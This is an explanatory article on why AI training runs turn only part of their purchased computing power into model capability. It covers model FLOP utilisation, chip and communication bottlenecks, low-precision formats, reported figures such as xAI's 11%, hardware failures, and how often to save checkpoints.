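# Inefficiencies in AI training and what they imply for the pace of capability progress

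## How a training run turns computing power into capability

Inefficiency in AI training is the gap between the computing power a developer pays for and the part that improves a released model. Chips run well below their rated speed, machines break down mid-run, experiments use much of the computing power, and the learning algorithm improves the model less per calculation than a better one would. Over many years, more computing power has produced more capable models, so the size of this gap and how quickly developers close it affect when a given capability arrives.

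A training run uses computing power to adjust the parameters of a neural network, which is a long series of matrix multiplications. The parameters are the numbers in the matrices. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. A language model reads text as tokens, which are fragments about the size of a short word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token for English.

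Training repeats one step many times. In the forward pass, the model receives a batch of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares those probabilities with the tokens that actually follow and computes the loss, the average prediction error. In the backward pass, it works back through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. An algorithm called the optimiser then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Based on the batch sizes and durations in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), training Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, took about 470,000 steps of around three seconds each, with about 50 million tokens per step.

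In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model into something useful. It includes imitation of good answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training used to be a small addition at the end, but it can now use more chip time than pre-training. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for about four weeks, roughly twice as much chip time.

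### Counting the arithmetic

Computing for training has a natural unit, the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how many a model needs. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass costs about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. The backward pass costs about twice that, since it has to compute the effect of each layer's parameters and also of each layer's inputs. The total is 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text:

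C = 6ND

where C is the training compute. Meta's figure for Llama 3 405B is 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which by this formula corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The formula leaves out the attention mechanism's comparisons between tokens, which require more computation as the model reads longer stretches of text at once. For Beam, the omission is about 2% of the total, but it can be larger. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives an operation count for an 8-billion-parameter model reading 8,192 tokens at a time, and attention makes up 22% of it. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, N means the parameters active for a given token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but activates 23.4 billion, so it needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary ("dense") model with 23.4 billion parameters.

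### Why one run needs thousands of chips

Training runs use many chips partly because a single chip would take too long. In the main stage of the Llama 3 run, Meta's NVIDIA H100 chips each sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second. A single chip at that speed would have needed 3,000 years.

Training is also limited by memory. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, counts 16 gigabytes for every billion parameters: four for the parameters, four for the adjustments computed for them, and eight for the running averages that a standard optimiser keeps. A dense model of 1.5 trillion parameters would therefore need 24,000 gigabytes before processing any text. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 300 of them to hold that much.

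Engineers split the work in several ways at once. They give different groups of chips different parts of the batch, divide the network's layers among chips that work in sequence, and split individual matrices across chips. The chips must constantly exchange results, and no step can begin until the previous one has updated the parameters, so one failure can stop thousands of machines.

Adding chips also helps less beyond a certain point. Training steps happen one after another, so extra chips shorten a run mainly by letting each step process a larger batch. Foreman describes how doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps required up to a limit called the critical batch size, beyond which the saving shrinks. Past that limit, a developer can finish somewhat sooner only by using more FLOP to reach the same result.

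### From compute to loss, and from loss to capability

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. In their formula, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 when the model is the best size for each compute budget. Ten times the compute therefore lowers loss by about 11%, and doubling the compute lowers it by about 3%.

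Because that curve is so flat, a change in method that lowers the loss by only 1% has the same effect as using 22% more compute.

A compute budget also has to be divided between a bigger model and more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that the two should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 21.2 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters. That ratio is still a reference point, but it doesn't describe current practice. Meta's fit for Llama 3 put the optimum nearer 40, and Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. A smaller model trained for longer needs more compute to reach a given loss but less to run for users afterwards.

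People buy models for their capabilities, and how those relate to loss is an empirical question. Meta forecast Llama 3's score on a science-question test in two stages. It used compute to predict the model's error on the correct answers, then used that error to predict accuracy. The forecast extrapolated across four orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly too low. Such relationships have to be fitted separately for each test, which is one reason researchers usually measure training efficiency in loss and then argue about how much capability a given loss implies.

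### The chain of factors

Between the purchase of chips and a finished model, a series of fractions multiplies together:

training compute = chips × rated speed × time × share given to final runs × productive time × MFU

How much capability comes out then depends on a last factor, the amount of learning that each FLOP yields.

A developer uses part of its computing power for final runs, which produce the models it releases, and the rest for experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Companies seldom publish the share that goes to final runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates it for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai by comparing their reported spending on computing with the estimated training cost of the models they released about a quarter later.

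Productive time, which engineers often call goodput, is the share of a run's clock time in which training advances and the progress is kept. When a machine fails, the run loses the time it takes to detect the fault and restart, plus any steps taken since the last saved copy of the model. Beam's pre-training had 77% productive time overall and 92% in its last fifth, after Reflection had repaired its infrastructure. Meta reported more than 90% for Llama 3.

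Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, describes the speed of training while it is running. It is the FLOP per second that the model's own mathematics requires at the achieved training speed, divided by the chips' rated maximum. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) writes it as

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ rated FLOP per second

MFU counts only the operations that the model needs. If chips repeat a calculation because they had no room to store the answer, they are busier but MFU doesn't rise. In a small run described in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), 128 H100s averaged 558 trillion FLOP per second each against a rated 989 trillion, an MFU of 56%. Large runs usually have a lower MFU, mostly because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Meta reported between 38% and 43%.

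NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists a rated speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes matrices with a particular pattern of zeros, which ordinary training does not have. The usable rating is half that, 989 trillion FLOP per second.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer devotes 100,000 H100s to one final pre-training run for 90 days. At their rated speed, the chips could perform 7.7×10²⁶ FLOP. With 90% productive time and 40% MFU, they perform 36% of that, or about 2.8×10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 6ND = 120N². That is enough compute to train a dense model of about 1.5 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

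Beam's pre-training shows the same arithmetic on a real run, one with larger losses.

| | 100,000-chip example | Beam pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 H100 | 6,144 GB300 |
| Rated speed per chip, FLOP per second | 9.89×10¹⁴ | 2.25×10¹⁵ |
| Duration | 90 days | 21.9 days |
| FLOP at rated speed | 7.7×10²⁶ | 2.6×10²⁵ |
| Productive time | 90% | 77% |
| MFU | 40% | 18% |
| Training compute | 2.8×10²⁶ | 3.6×10²⁴ |
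| Parameters active per token | 1.5 trillion | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 30 trillion | 23.8 trillion |

Beam's training compute can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data. The formula C = 6ND gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, within about a tenth of the chain's result. About 13% of what the chips could have done at full speed went into the model. The table uses the average MFU of 18% rather than the 21% that Reflection reached in steady running. After each restart, training took most of an hour to regain full speed, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* counts that slow period as lower MFU, not as lost productive time. Multiplying the 77% productive time by 21% would therefore leave out the slowdown after restarts.

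The example also assumes that all 100,000 chips work on the final run. A developer that used a quarter of its computing power for final runs would need four times as much in total to get the same model.

### Getting more from each FLOP

Two runs can use the same training compute and produce models of very different quality, because one has cleaner data, a better optimiser or a better-designed network. The compute multiplier measures this difference as the factor by which an improvement reduces the training compute needed for the same result. To estimate it, researchers train models of increasing size with the old method and fit a curve of loss against compute. They then train with the new method and use the curve to find how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares optimisers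 in this way. Reflection applied the same test to every change in Beam's pre-training recipe, calling the measure "compute efficiency". For example, a better filter for the quality of English web pages scored 1.35 on general web text against a widely used open filter, meaning that training with the open filter would have needed 35% more compute to match it.

These measurements are less certain than they look. Reflection found that it could not distinguish changes of less than 5% from random variation between runs, and that models with fewer than half a billion active parameters gave little useful signal. Multipliers measured separately also may not combine. Reflection periodically trained a larger model with many accepted changes, partly to find out how they interacted.

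A multiplier can also change with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function of compute rather than as one number. It compares the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. Testing only the smallest models would have greatly undervalued the transformer, and it would overvalue an improvement that shrinks with scale.

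Effective compute combines the two sources of progress by multiplying training compute by the compute multipliers gained since a reference date. If methods improve tenfold after that date, the example run of 2.8×10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 2.8×10²⁷ FLOP, the amount a developer with the old methods would have needed to match it. An early estimate, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), was that effective compute for the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute accounted for a factor of 300,000 and better methods for the remaining factor of 25.

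Effective compute has weaknesses as a concept. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that it is defined only relative to a chosen measure of performance, so one model can have different values for loss and for a programming test. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, causes another problem. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a known level of capability, but, as Epoch AI points out, someone must first have trained the stronger model. Distillation therefore makes it easier to match existing capabilities without advancing the frontier by the same factor.

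### Losses with a ceiling and losses without one

The fractions in the chain cannot exceed one, so perfect reliability and perfect chip use together would multiply training compute by only 2.8 in the 100,000-chip example. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, removing every hardware loss in the example would equal less than eight months of growth, and a developer could make that gain only once.

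Engineers could recover even less than that. *Deep Ignorance* cites a practical maximum for the H100 of 794.5 trillion FLOP per second on the matrix multiplications that dominate training, about 80% of the rating. The maximum depends on the hardware and the number format. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so a run that uses 4-bit numbers can exceed 100% MFU if the engineers still divide by the 16-bit rating, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* explains. MFU cannot exceed 100% when they divide by the rating for the format in use.

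No one has derived a useful limit on how much a model can learn per FLOP. Scaling laws usually include a floor below which no model's loss can fall, because text is partly unpredictable. That floor limits how well a model can predict, but it doesn't determine how many FLOP a model needs to get close to it.

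## Why chips run below their rated speed

In the 100,000-chip example, failures waste 10% of the running time, and in the remaining time the chips do only 40% of the calculations they could. An MFU of 40% is still good, since engineers consider 35–50% healthy, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026).

Meta divides MFU into two factors: the MFU that a model's layers reach on a single chip, and the share of that speed that remains when thousands of chips train together. Slow memory and limited power slow each chip, and communication, waiting and repeated calculations slow the group further.

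### Memory traffic and power

A chip can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from its memory. NVIDIA rates its GB200 at 2,500 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, and *LatentMoE* (2026) gives its memory bandwidth as 8 trillion bytes per second. The chip therefore has to perform at least 312 FLOP for every byte it moves, or it will spend part of its time waiting. Engineers express this limit with the roofline formula:

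attainable speed = min(rated speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP per byte moved. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ FLOP. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the intensity is n/3. With 4,096 rows, that is 1,365 FLOP per byte, and memory isn't the constraint. With 512 rows, it is 171, and a GB200 can reach at most 55% of its rated speed. Adding two matrices takes only one FLOP per six bytes moved, whatever their size, so a GB200 doing only matrix additions would run at about 0.05% of its rated speed.

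Training includes many simple operations of that sort, such as rescaling the numbers that pass between layers. They take a lot of time but add little to the FLOP count, since matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the arithmetic in a transformer layer. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication filled about 70% of execution time for Llama 3 405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model whose many small sub-networks need many small multiplications. Standard monitoring tools can hide the problem. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* notes that a chip's utilisation reading may stay high while the chip waits for memory and its MFU drops.

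Power also limits a chip's speed. The H100's rating is based on its matrix units running at 1,830 megahertz, but the chip slows its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. When Pedersen and colleagues made an H100 multiply large matrices continuously, the clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, 74% of the speed used in the rating. At that clock speed, the chip could not have come close to 100% MFU, even without any waiting.

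### Communication between chips

The four main ways of dividing training among chips have different communication costs.

In data parallelism, groups of chips train copies of the model on different parts of the batch, then average the adjustments they computed so that the copies stay identical. Much of this exchange can happen while the backward pass is still running.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip computes part of a result, and the chips have to combine the parts within every layer before they can continue, which requires very fast links. In the machines that Reflection used for Beam, a chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to others in its own rack but only 50 gigabytes per second to another rack, so Reflection kept tensor parallelism inside the rack. Splitting also leaves each chip with smaller matrices, which lowers arithmetic intensity. In *H100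 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) report that although fast links joined eight H100s, it was better to split each layer of the older model GPT-3 across only four, because an eight-way split left one side of the matrices 1,536 numbers long.

Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by putting its sub-networks, called experts, on different chips. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them. When 64 chips share a layer, each chip holds four experts, and most tokens have to travel to other chips and back. NVIDIA's engineers found that, without optimisation, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time when the experts are spread across several machines. The model uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for each token, so the chips have little arithmetic to do while the data travels.

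Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a block of consecutive layers. The chips exchange data only where one block ends and the next begins, which suits the slower links between racks, but this arrangement creates idle time.

The physical location of the chips affects training speed for all four methods. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning machines at random on a 512-chip cluster can make training two to three times slower because the traffic congests the network.

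### Idle time in a pipeline

At the start of a training step, only the first stage of a pipeline has work. The last stage waits until a piece of the batch has passed through all the others, and the early stages run out of work before the end of the step. To shorten the wait, engineers split the batch into micro-batches, so a stage can pass one on and begin the next.

Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage spends the same time on each micro-batch. Each stage works for m units of time. The last stage starts p − 1 units late, so the whole process takes m + p − 1 units, and each stage is idle for this fraction of it:

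idle fraction = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages and 64 micro-batches, the idle fraction is 15/79, or 19%. Doubling the number of micro-batches to 128 reduces it to 15/143, about 10%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a typical loss of 15–25% for four stages, which corresponds to between 9 and 17 micro-batches.

Using more micro-batches requires either a larger batch, which eventually exceeds the critical batch size, or smaller micro-batches, which lower arithmetic intensity. Engineers can also give each chip several short blocks of layers from different parts of the network instead of one long block. Work then reaches the last chip sooner, but the chips must exchange data more often.

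Chips with more memory need fewer stages. NVIDIA used eight stages for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, and four on GB200s, which have 192. Both setups imply 128 micro-batches, so the formula gives idle fractions of 5% for the H100s and 2% for the GB200s.

### Uneven load

A training step ends when the slowest chip finishes, so if work is divided unevenly, the others wait. In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts can receive far more tokens than the rest. Splitting a long document across several chips also causes imbalance, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so later parts of the document need more work. To balance the work, Reflection cut each document into twice as many pieces as there were chips and gave the first chip the first and last pieces, the next chip the second and second-to-last, and so on.

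The programs that control the chips also pause briefly now and then to clear unused memory. If they pause at different times, each pause holds up the whole run. Reflection turned off the automatic clearing and had every program clear memory at the same time, once every 50 steps.

### Recomputation

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. For Llama 3 405B, the *Megatron Core* report estimates about 5,600 gigabytes of intermediate results, compared with 810 gigabytes for the parameters. When memory runs short, the software can discard these results and recalculate them later.

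Full recomputation adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform about 8N FLOP per token instead of 6N. MFU excludes the extra 2N, but hardware FLOP utilisation, which NVIDIA (2026) describes, includes it. With full recomputation, 40% hardware FLOP utilisation therefore corresponds to 30% MFU. Beam's pre-training needed no recomputation, but its reinforcement learning on long texts used full recomputation.

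### How the losses add up

Training a dense model on H100s can run at about 40% of the chips' rated speed without any single serious fault. *Deep Ignorance* puts the practical maximum for matrix multiplication at 80% of the rating. If multiplication fills 70% of the working time, the chip averages 56%. Pipeline idle time of 10–19% and communication delays of 10–15% then reduce that to between 39% and 45%. These percentages come from different models and clusters, so the result is only an illustration, but it shows why engineers rarely find one fix that doubles MFU in a well-tuned run.

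Bad configuration can also slow chips down. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model training on 256 H100s with a debugging option left on by mistake. The option added a slow check to every exchange between chips, and turning it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

### Fused kernels and overlap

A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip. If one kernel multiplies two matrices and another rescales the result, the first has to write its output to memory and the second has to read it back. A fused kernel does both jobs while the numbers are still in the chip's small, fast internal memory.

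FlashAttention applies this idea to the attention mechanism. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a table of scores comparing every pair of tokens has 67 million entries, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each, and a model needs many such tables in every layer. A straightforward program writes each table to memory, then reads it back to turn each row of scores into weights that sum to one. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks. It keeps a running total for each row and corrects the earlier partial results as new blocks arrive, so it never stores the whole table. It recomputes the blocks in the backward pass. Training is faster despite the extra arithmetic because there is far less memory traffic.

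Communication adds less time to a run when it overlaps with arithmetic, but the two can compete for the same parts of the chip. Reflection found that one rescaling kernel occupied so many of the chip's processors that the communication programs couldn't run at the same time. Switching to another version of the kernel cut the time per step by 10%.

Software improvements of this sort can take years to arrive after a new chip. Patel and Nishball report that in benchmarks of GPT-3 on the same 128 H100s, MFU with 16-bit numbers rose from 34% to 54% between January and December 2024 as NVIDIA updated its software.

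### Smaller number formats

Most training has used a 16-bit format called BF16. Newer chips can also multiply 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits halves the memory traffic and roughly doubles the rated speed, so a GB200 is rated at 5,000 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers and 10,000 trillion with 4-bit ones.

Eight-bit formats risk rounding error because eight bits can represent only 256 different values. Formats such as MXFP8 therefore store a shared scaling factor for each small block of numbers, which lets the same few values cover a suitable range in each block. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports that a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, trained in MXFP8 on a trillion tokens, ended with a loss within 0.1% of the BF16 result. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, though, making up for a 0.1% higher loss would take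 about 2% more compute. Engineers usually keep the most sensitive calculations in larger formats.

A faster number format can lower MFU while it speeds up training. NVIDIA's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s ran at 857 trillion FLOP per second per chip in BF16 and 1,048 trillion in MXFP8. Training was 22% faster in MXFP8, but the chip's rated speed is twice as high in that format, so MFU fell from 34% to 21%.

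The gain was modest because the format speeds up only part of the work. If matrix multiplication fills half of each step, doubling its speed removes a quarter of the step, which makes training at most 33% faster. Converting numbers between formats takes away some of that gain. On the GB200, the CPU also became a bottleneck because it could not send instructions to the chip quickly enough. Dense models gain more. In the GPT-3 benchmark at the end of 2024, the 8-bit run was about 46% faster than the BF16 run and used a third less energy per token, even though its MFU was lower (39.5% versus 54%).

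Sometimes using lower-precision numbers doesn't speed up training. Pedersen and colleagues followed a month of pre-training that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers on 6,144 GB200s. When the engineers switched to BF16 alone for debugging, the speed stayed roughly the same and the reported MFU went up. MFU is therefore a poor way to compare two formats. Comparing tokens per second at equal final loss shows directly which is better.

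### Published figures

Most of the recent figures are lower than the 38–43% that Meta reported for Llama 3 in 2024. The table lists the newest first. The percentages in the *Megatron Core* rows are NVIDIA's measured speeds divided by the chip's rated speed for the number format in use.

| Training run | Year | Chips | Format | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, pre-training, steady running | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
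| Beam, later training on texts of 32,000 tokens | 2026 | GB300 | 16-bit | 13.7% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam, later training on texts of 512,000 tokens | 2026 | GB300 | 16-bit | 7.7% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 2026 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 34% | *Megatron Core* |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 2026 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 21% | *Megatron Core* |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 2026 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 19% | *Megatron Core* |
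| Qwen3-235B, benchmark | 2026 | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 32% | *Megatron Core* |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 2025 | 2,304 H100 | 16-bit | 54% | Patel and Nishball |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 2025 | 2,304 H100 | 8-bit | 43% | Patel and Nishball |
| Llama 3 405B, Meta's own run | 2024 | about 16,000 H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% | Meta |

Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic per byte they move, and chips' calculating speed has grown faster than the speed of the rest of the system, so the decline does not mean that engineers have become worse at their work. At 21% MFU, each of Beam's newer chips still performed about 470 trillion FLOP per second, somewhat more than the 400 trillion of Meta's H100s. But Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it has to run much faster than an H100 for the upgrade to pay off.

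Beam's lowest figures probably overstate the loss, because Reflection's FLOP count omits the attention mechanism's comparisons, which make up a much larger share of the computation when texts are very long.

Small models don't necessarily use chips more efficiently. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports that further training of two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on Turkish legal text ran at 19–21% MFU on H100s.

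Vendors' benchmarks show what is possible under good conditions. In its DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 benchmarks, NVIDIA forced the models to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert, which removes the loss from uneven loads that occurs in real training. Patel and Nishball's figures come from NVIDIA's own cluster and scripts. They report 54% of rated speed for Llama 3 405B, compared with 41% in the main stage of Meta's run, which used an earlier version of the software and about seven times as many chips.

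NVIDIA's measurements of its own everyday work are less flattering, which makes them more informative. Pedersen and colleagues found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks across a group of the company's clusters. The mean was 25% in a separate set of 608 H100 training jobs. The summary of NVIDIA's December 2026 article uses a hardware measure close to MFU and gives an average of 17.2% for language-model training across the fleet and 30–40% for the best-tuned runs.

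Developers can also miscalculate MFU. One of the 608 jobs, a mixture-of-experts run on 288 chips, reported 54% MFU, among the best in the fleet. The software assumed that the experts handled wider matrices than they did, so it counted about three times as many FLOP as the job performed. The corrected figure was 18%. An unusually high MFU for a new kind of model is worth checking against the hardware's own counters.

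### The 11% figure from xAI

In April 2026, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* described an internal memo from Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had just taken charge of xAI. Nicolls called the company's training performance "embarrassingly low" and promised a significant improvement within two months. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* then reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%.

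MFU measures speed, so every one of xAI's chips could have been busy at 11% of its rated speed. Some of the coverage, such as Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, misread the figure to mean that only about 60,000 of the chips were in use.

It matters more whether the figure describes one training run or all of xAI's chips, and neither news report makes this clear. For a large pre-training run, 11% would be very poor, though not unheard of. Nine of NVIDIA's jobs, each on 5,888 H100s, averaged 13.6%. An 11% average over the whole fleet would be easier to explain. The Information presents the figure alongside xAI's total of about 500,000 chips and says that researchers use chips in bursts and pause to study the results. If idle chips count as zero, the fleet would average 11% with just over a quarter of its chips running at a healthy 40%. NVIDIA's fleet averages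 about 20%, so xAI would be at roughly half the level of an experienced operator, rather than a quarter.

Reinforcement learning could lower a fleet average further, because most of the chips generate the model's attempts instead of training it. Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 generating chips per training chip for Beam. If xAI used the same ratio and counted only the training arithmetic, 40% MFU on the training chips would average 6–8% across the fleet.

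Mixing chip generations explains less of the low utilization than the coverage suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* relays an analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which attributes the problem to combining about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s in one cluster. If all of them shared one run equally, the GB200s would have to wait for the slower chips. But the H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, and the GB200s account for only a fifth of the cluster's total rated speed. Holding every chip to the H100's pace would waste about 12% of that total, enough to lower MFU from 40% to 35%. Software not tuned for each type of chip could add to the loss, but the waiting alone cannot bring MFU down to 11%.

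The 11% figure is more likely a fleet average, which may already account for idle chips, restarts and small experiments. Using it as MFU in the chain of factors, and then adjusting for productive time and the share of experiments, could count the same losses twice.

Idle chips have since become more expensive for the company, because SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic and Google for billions of dollars. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Elon Musk has warned engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offence.

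## Failures, restarts and idle time

Even a run with a good MFU makes no progress while it is stopped, and on a large cluster failures can stop it several times a day.

In a synchronous run, where the chips move from step to step together, one failed chip leaves the rest waiting for data that never arrives. They can't continue without it, because it may hold a part of the model that the other chips lack, and because standard communication software fixes the list of participants when a job starts. Engineers usually stop the whole job, replace the faulty machine and restart every chip from the last checkpoint, which stores the model, the optimiser's running averages and the run's position in the training data.

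A failure in any one machine can stop the job, so the average time between job failures is roughly the average for a single machine divided by the number of machines. In Foreman's example, each machine fails about once a year, so a job using 16,000 of them would fail about 44 times a day.

When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Each server held eight chips, so this was about one interruption per server every nine months. Productive time still exceeded 90%. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips, with about one interruption per server every 14 months. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, most often through faults in the chips' memory, and productive time was 95–97%.

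ByteDance has reached similar levels. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports productive time of up to 97% in a three-month run on 9,600 chips. Beam's pre-training was productive only 77% of the time on 6,144 chips, so at these sizes the maturity of the hardware and software seems to matter more than the number of chips.

People also stop runs on purpose, to change the code or the data. Such stops made up 20 of the 175 incidents in ByteDance's three-month run, and 31 of the 125 in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model. The second run had more of them because its code was newer and needed more changes. ByteDance now delays non-urgent changes until the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway, but for no more than 24 hours.

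### From fault to restart

A crash that produces an error message is fairly easy to handle. At ByteDance, detecting one takes about a minute, and tracing it to a machine takes 2 to 15 minutes. A hang takes longer to detect because the chips wait for one another, and the software may report nothing until a time limit of 30 or 60 minutes expires. Foreman describes a run on the Aurora supercomputer that hung after its 37th step for half an hour before a watchdog program shut it down.

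To find the cause of a hang, ByteDance's software compares what every process was doing when training stopped. Most healthy machines are at the same point in the program. The software looks for a group, such as one pipeline, that includes all the machines at other points, and removes the whole group. It may discard eight machines when only one or two are faulty, but Wan and colleagues consider that less wasteful than leaving thousands of chips idle during a more careful search.

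Restarts get slower as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that opening the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. Finding replacement machines can add as much as five minutes, unless the operator keeps spares ready. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which is only four for a job with 1,024 machines.

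Smaller operators can lose much more time per failure. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) follows the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 chips. Loading the checkpoint and data typically took 31 minutes. When people restarted the job by hand, median downtime was 3.3 hours and the longest was 53, because some failures happened at night or at weekends. Automatic retries cut the median to 1.9 hours in the four cases where they worked, but two-thirds of retry sequences failed, mostly because of software or network faults that restarting could not fix.

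### How often to save

After a restart, the run has to redo everything since the last checkpoint. Frequent saving reduces that loss but interrupts training more often. Let δ be the time a save takes, τ the interval between saves and M the mean time between failures. Saving costs a fraction δ/τ of the time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys τ/2 of work once in every M, so the total is

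loss ≈ δ/τ + τ/2M

The loss is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives the best interval:

τ = √(2δM)

At that interval, the loss is √(2δ/M).

| Time to save (δ) | Time between failures (M) | Best interval (τ) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 hours | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 10.5% |
| 1 second | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 3.3% |

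If a cluster grows sixfold and M falls from three hours to 30 minutes, saving a checkpoint has to become six times faster to keep the share of time lost from rising.

The formula assumes that failures occur at random and that M is much longer than τ, so the 26% is approximate. It also leaves out the time spent detecting failures and restarting. A ten-minute recovery takes up about 6% of the time if failures come every three hours, and a third if they come every 30 minutes.

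The interval between saves doesn't have to be exact. In the main phase of the run that Lablup studied, saving took about 18 seconds and the run failed every 56 hours on average, which gives a best interval of 45 minutes. The operators saved every 134 minutes, about a third as often, and the time lost was 2.2% instead of 1.3%.

### Faster saving and partial restarts

The simplest way to reduce δ is to let training continue while the data is being saved. The chips quickly copy their state into the machine's ordinary memory, and a background program then writes it to storage. For a 20-billion-parameter model with a 232-gigabyte checkpoint, Foreman measured a pause of 5.4 seconds with this method and 23.6 seconds without it. On more than 512 machines, however, an early version of the background writing competed with training for the network and crashed the job.

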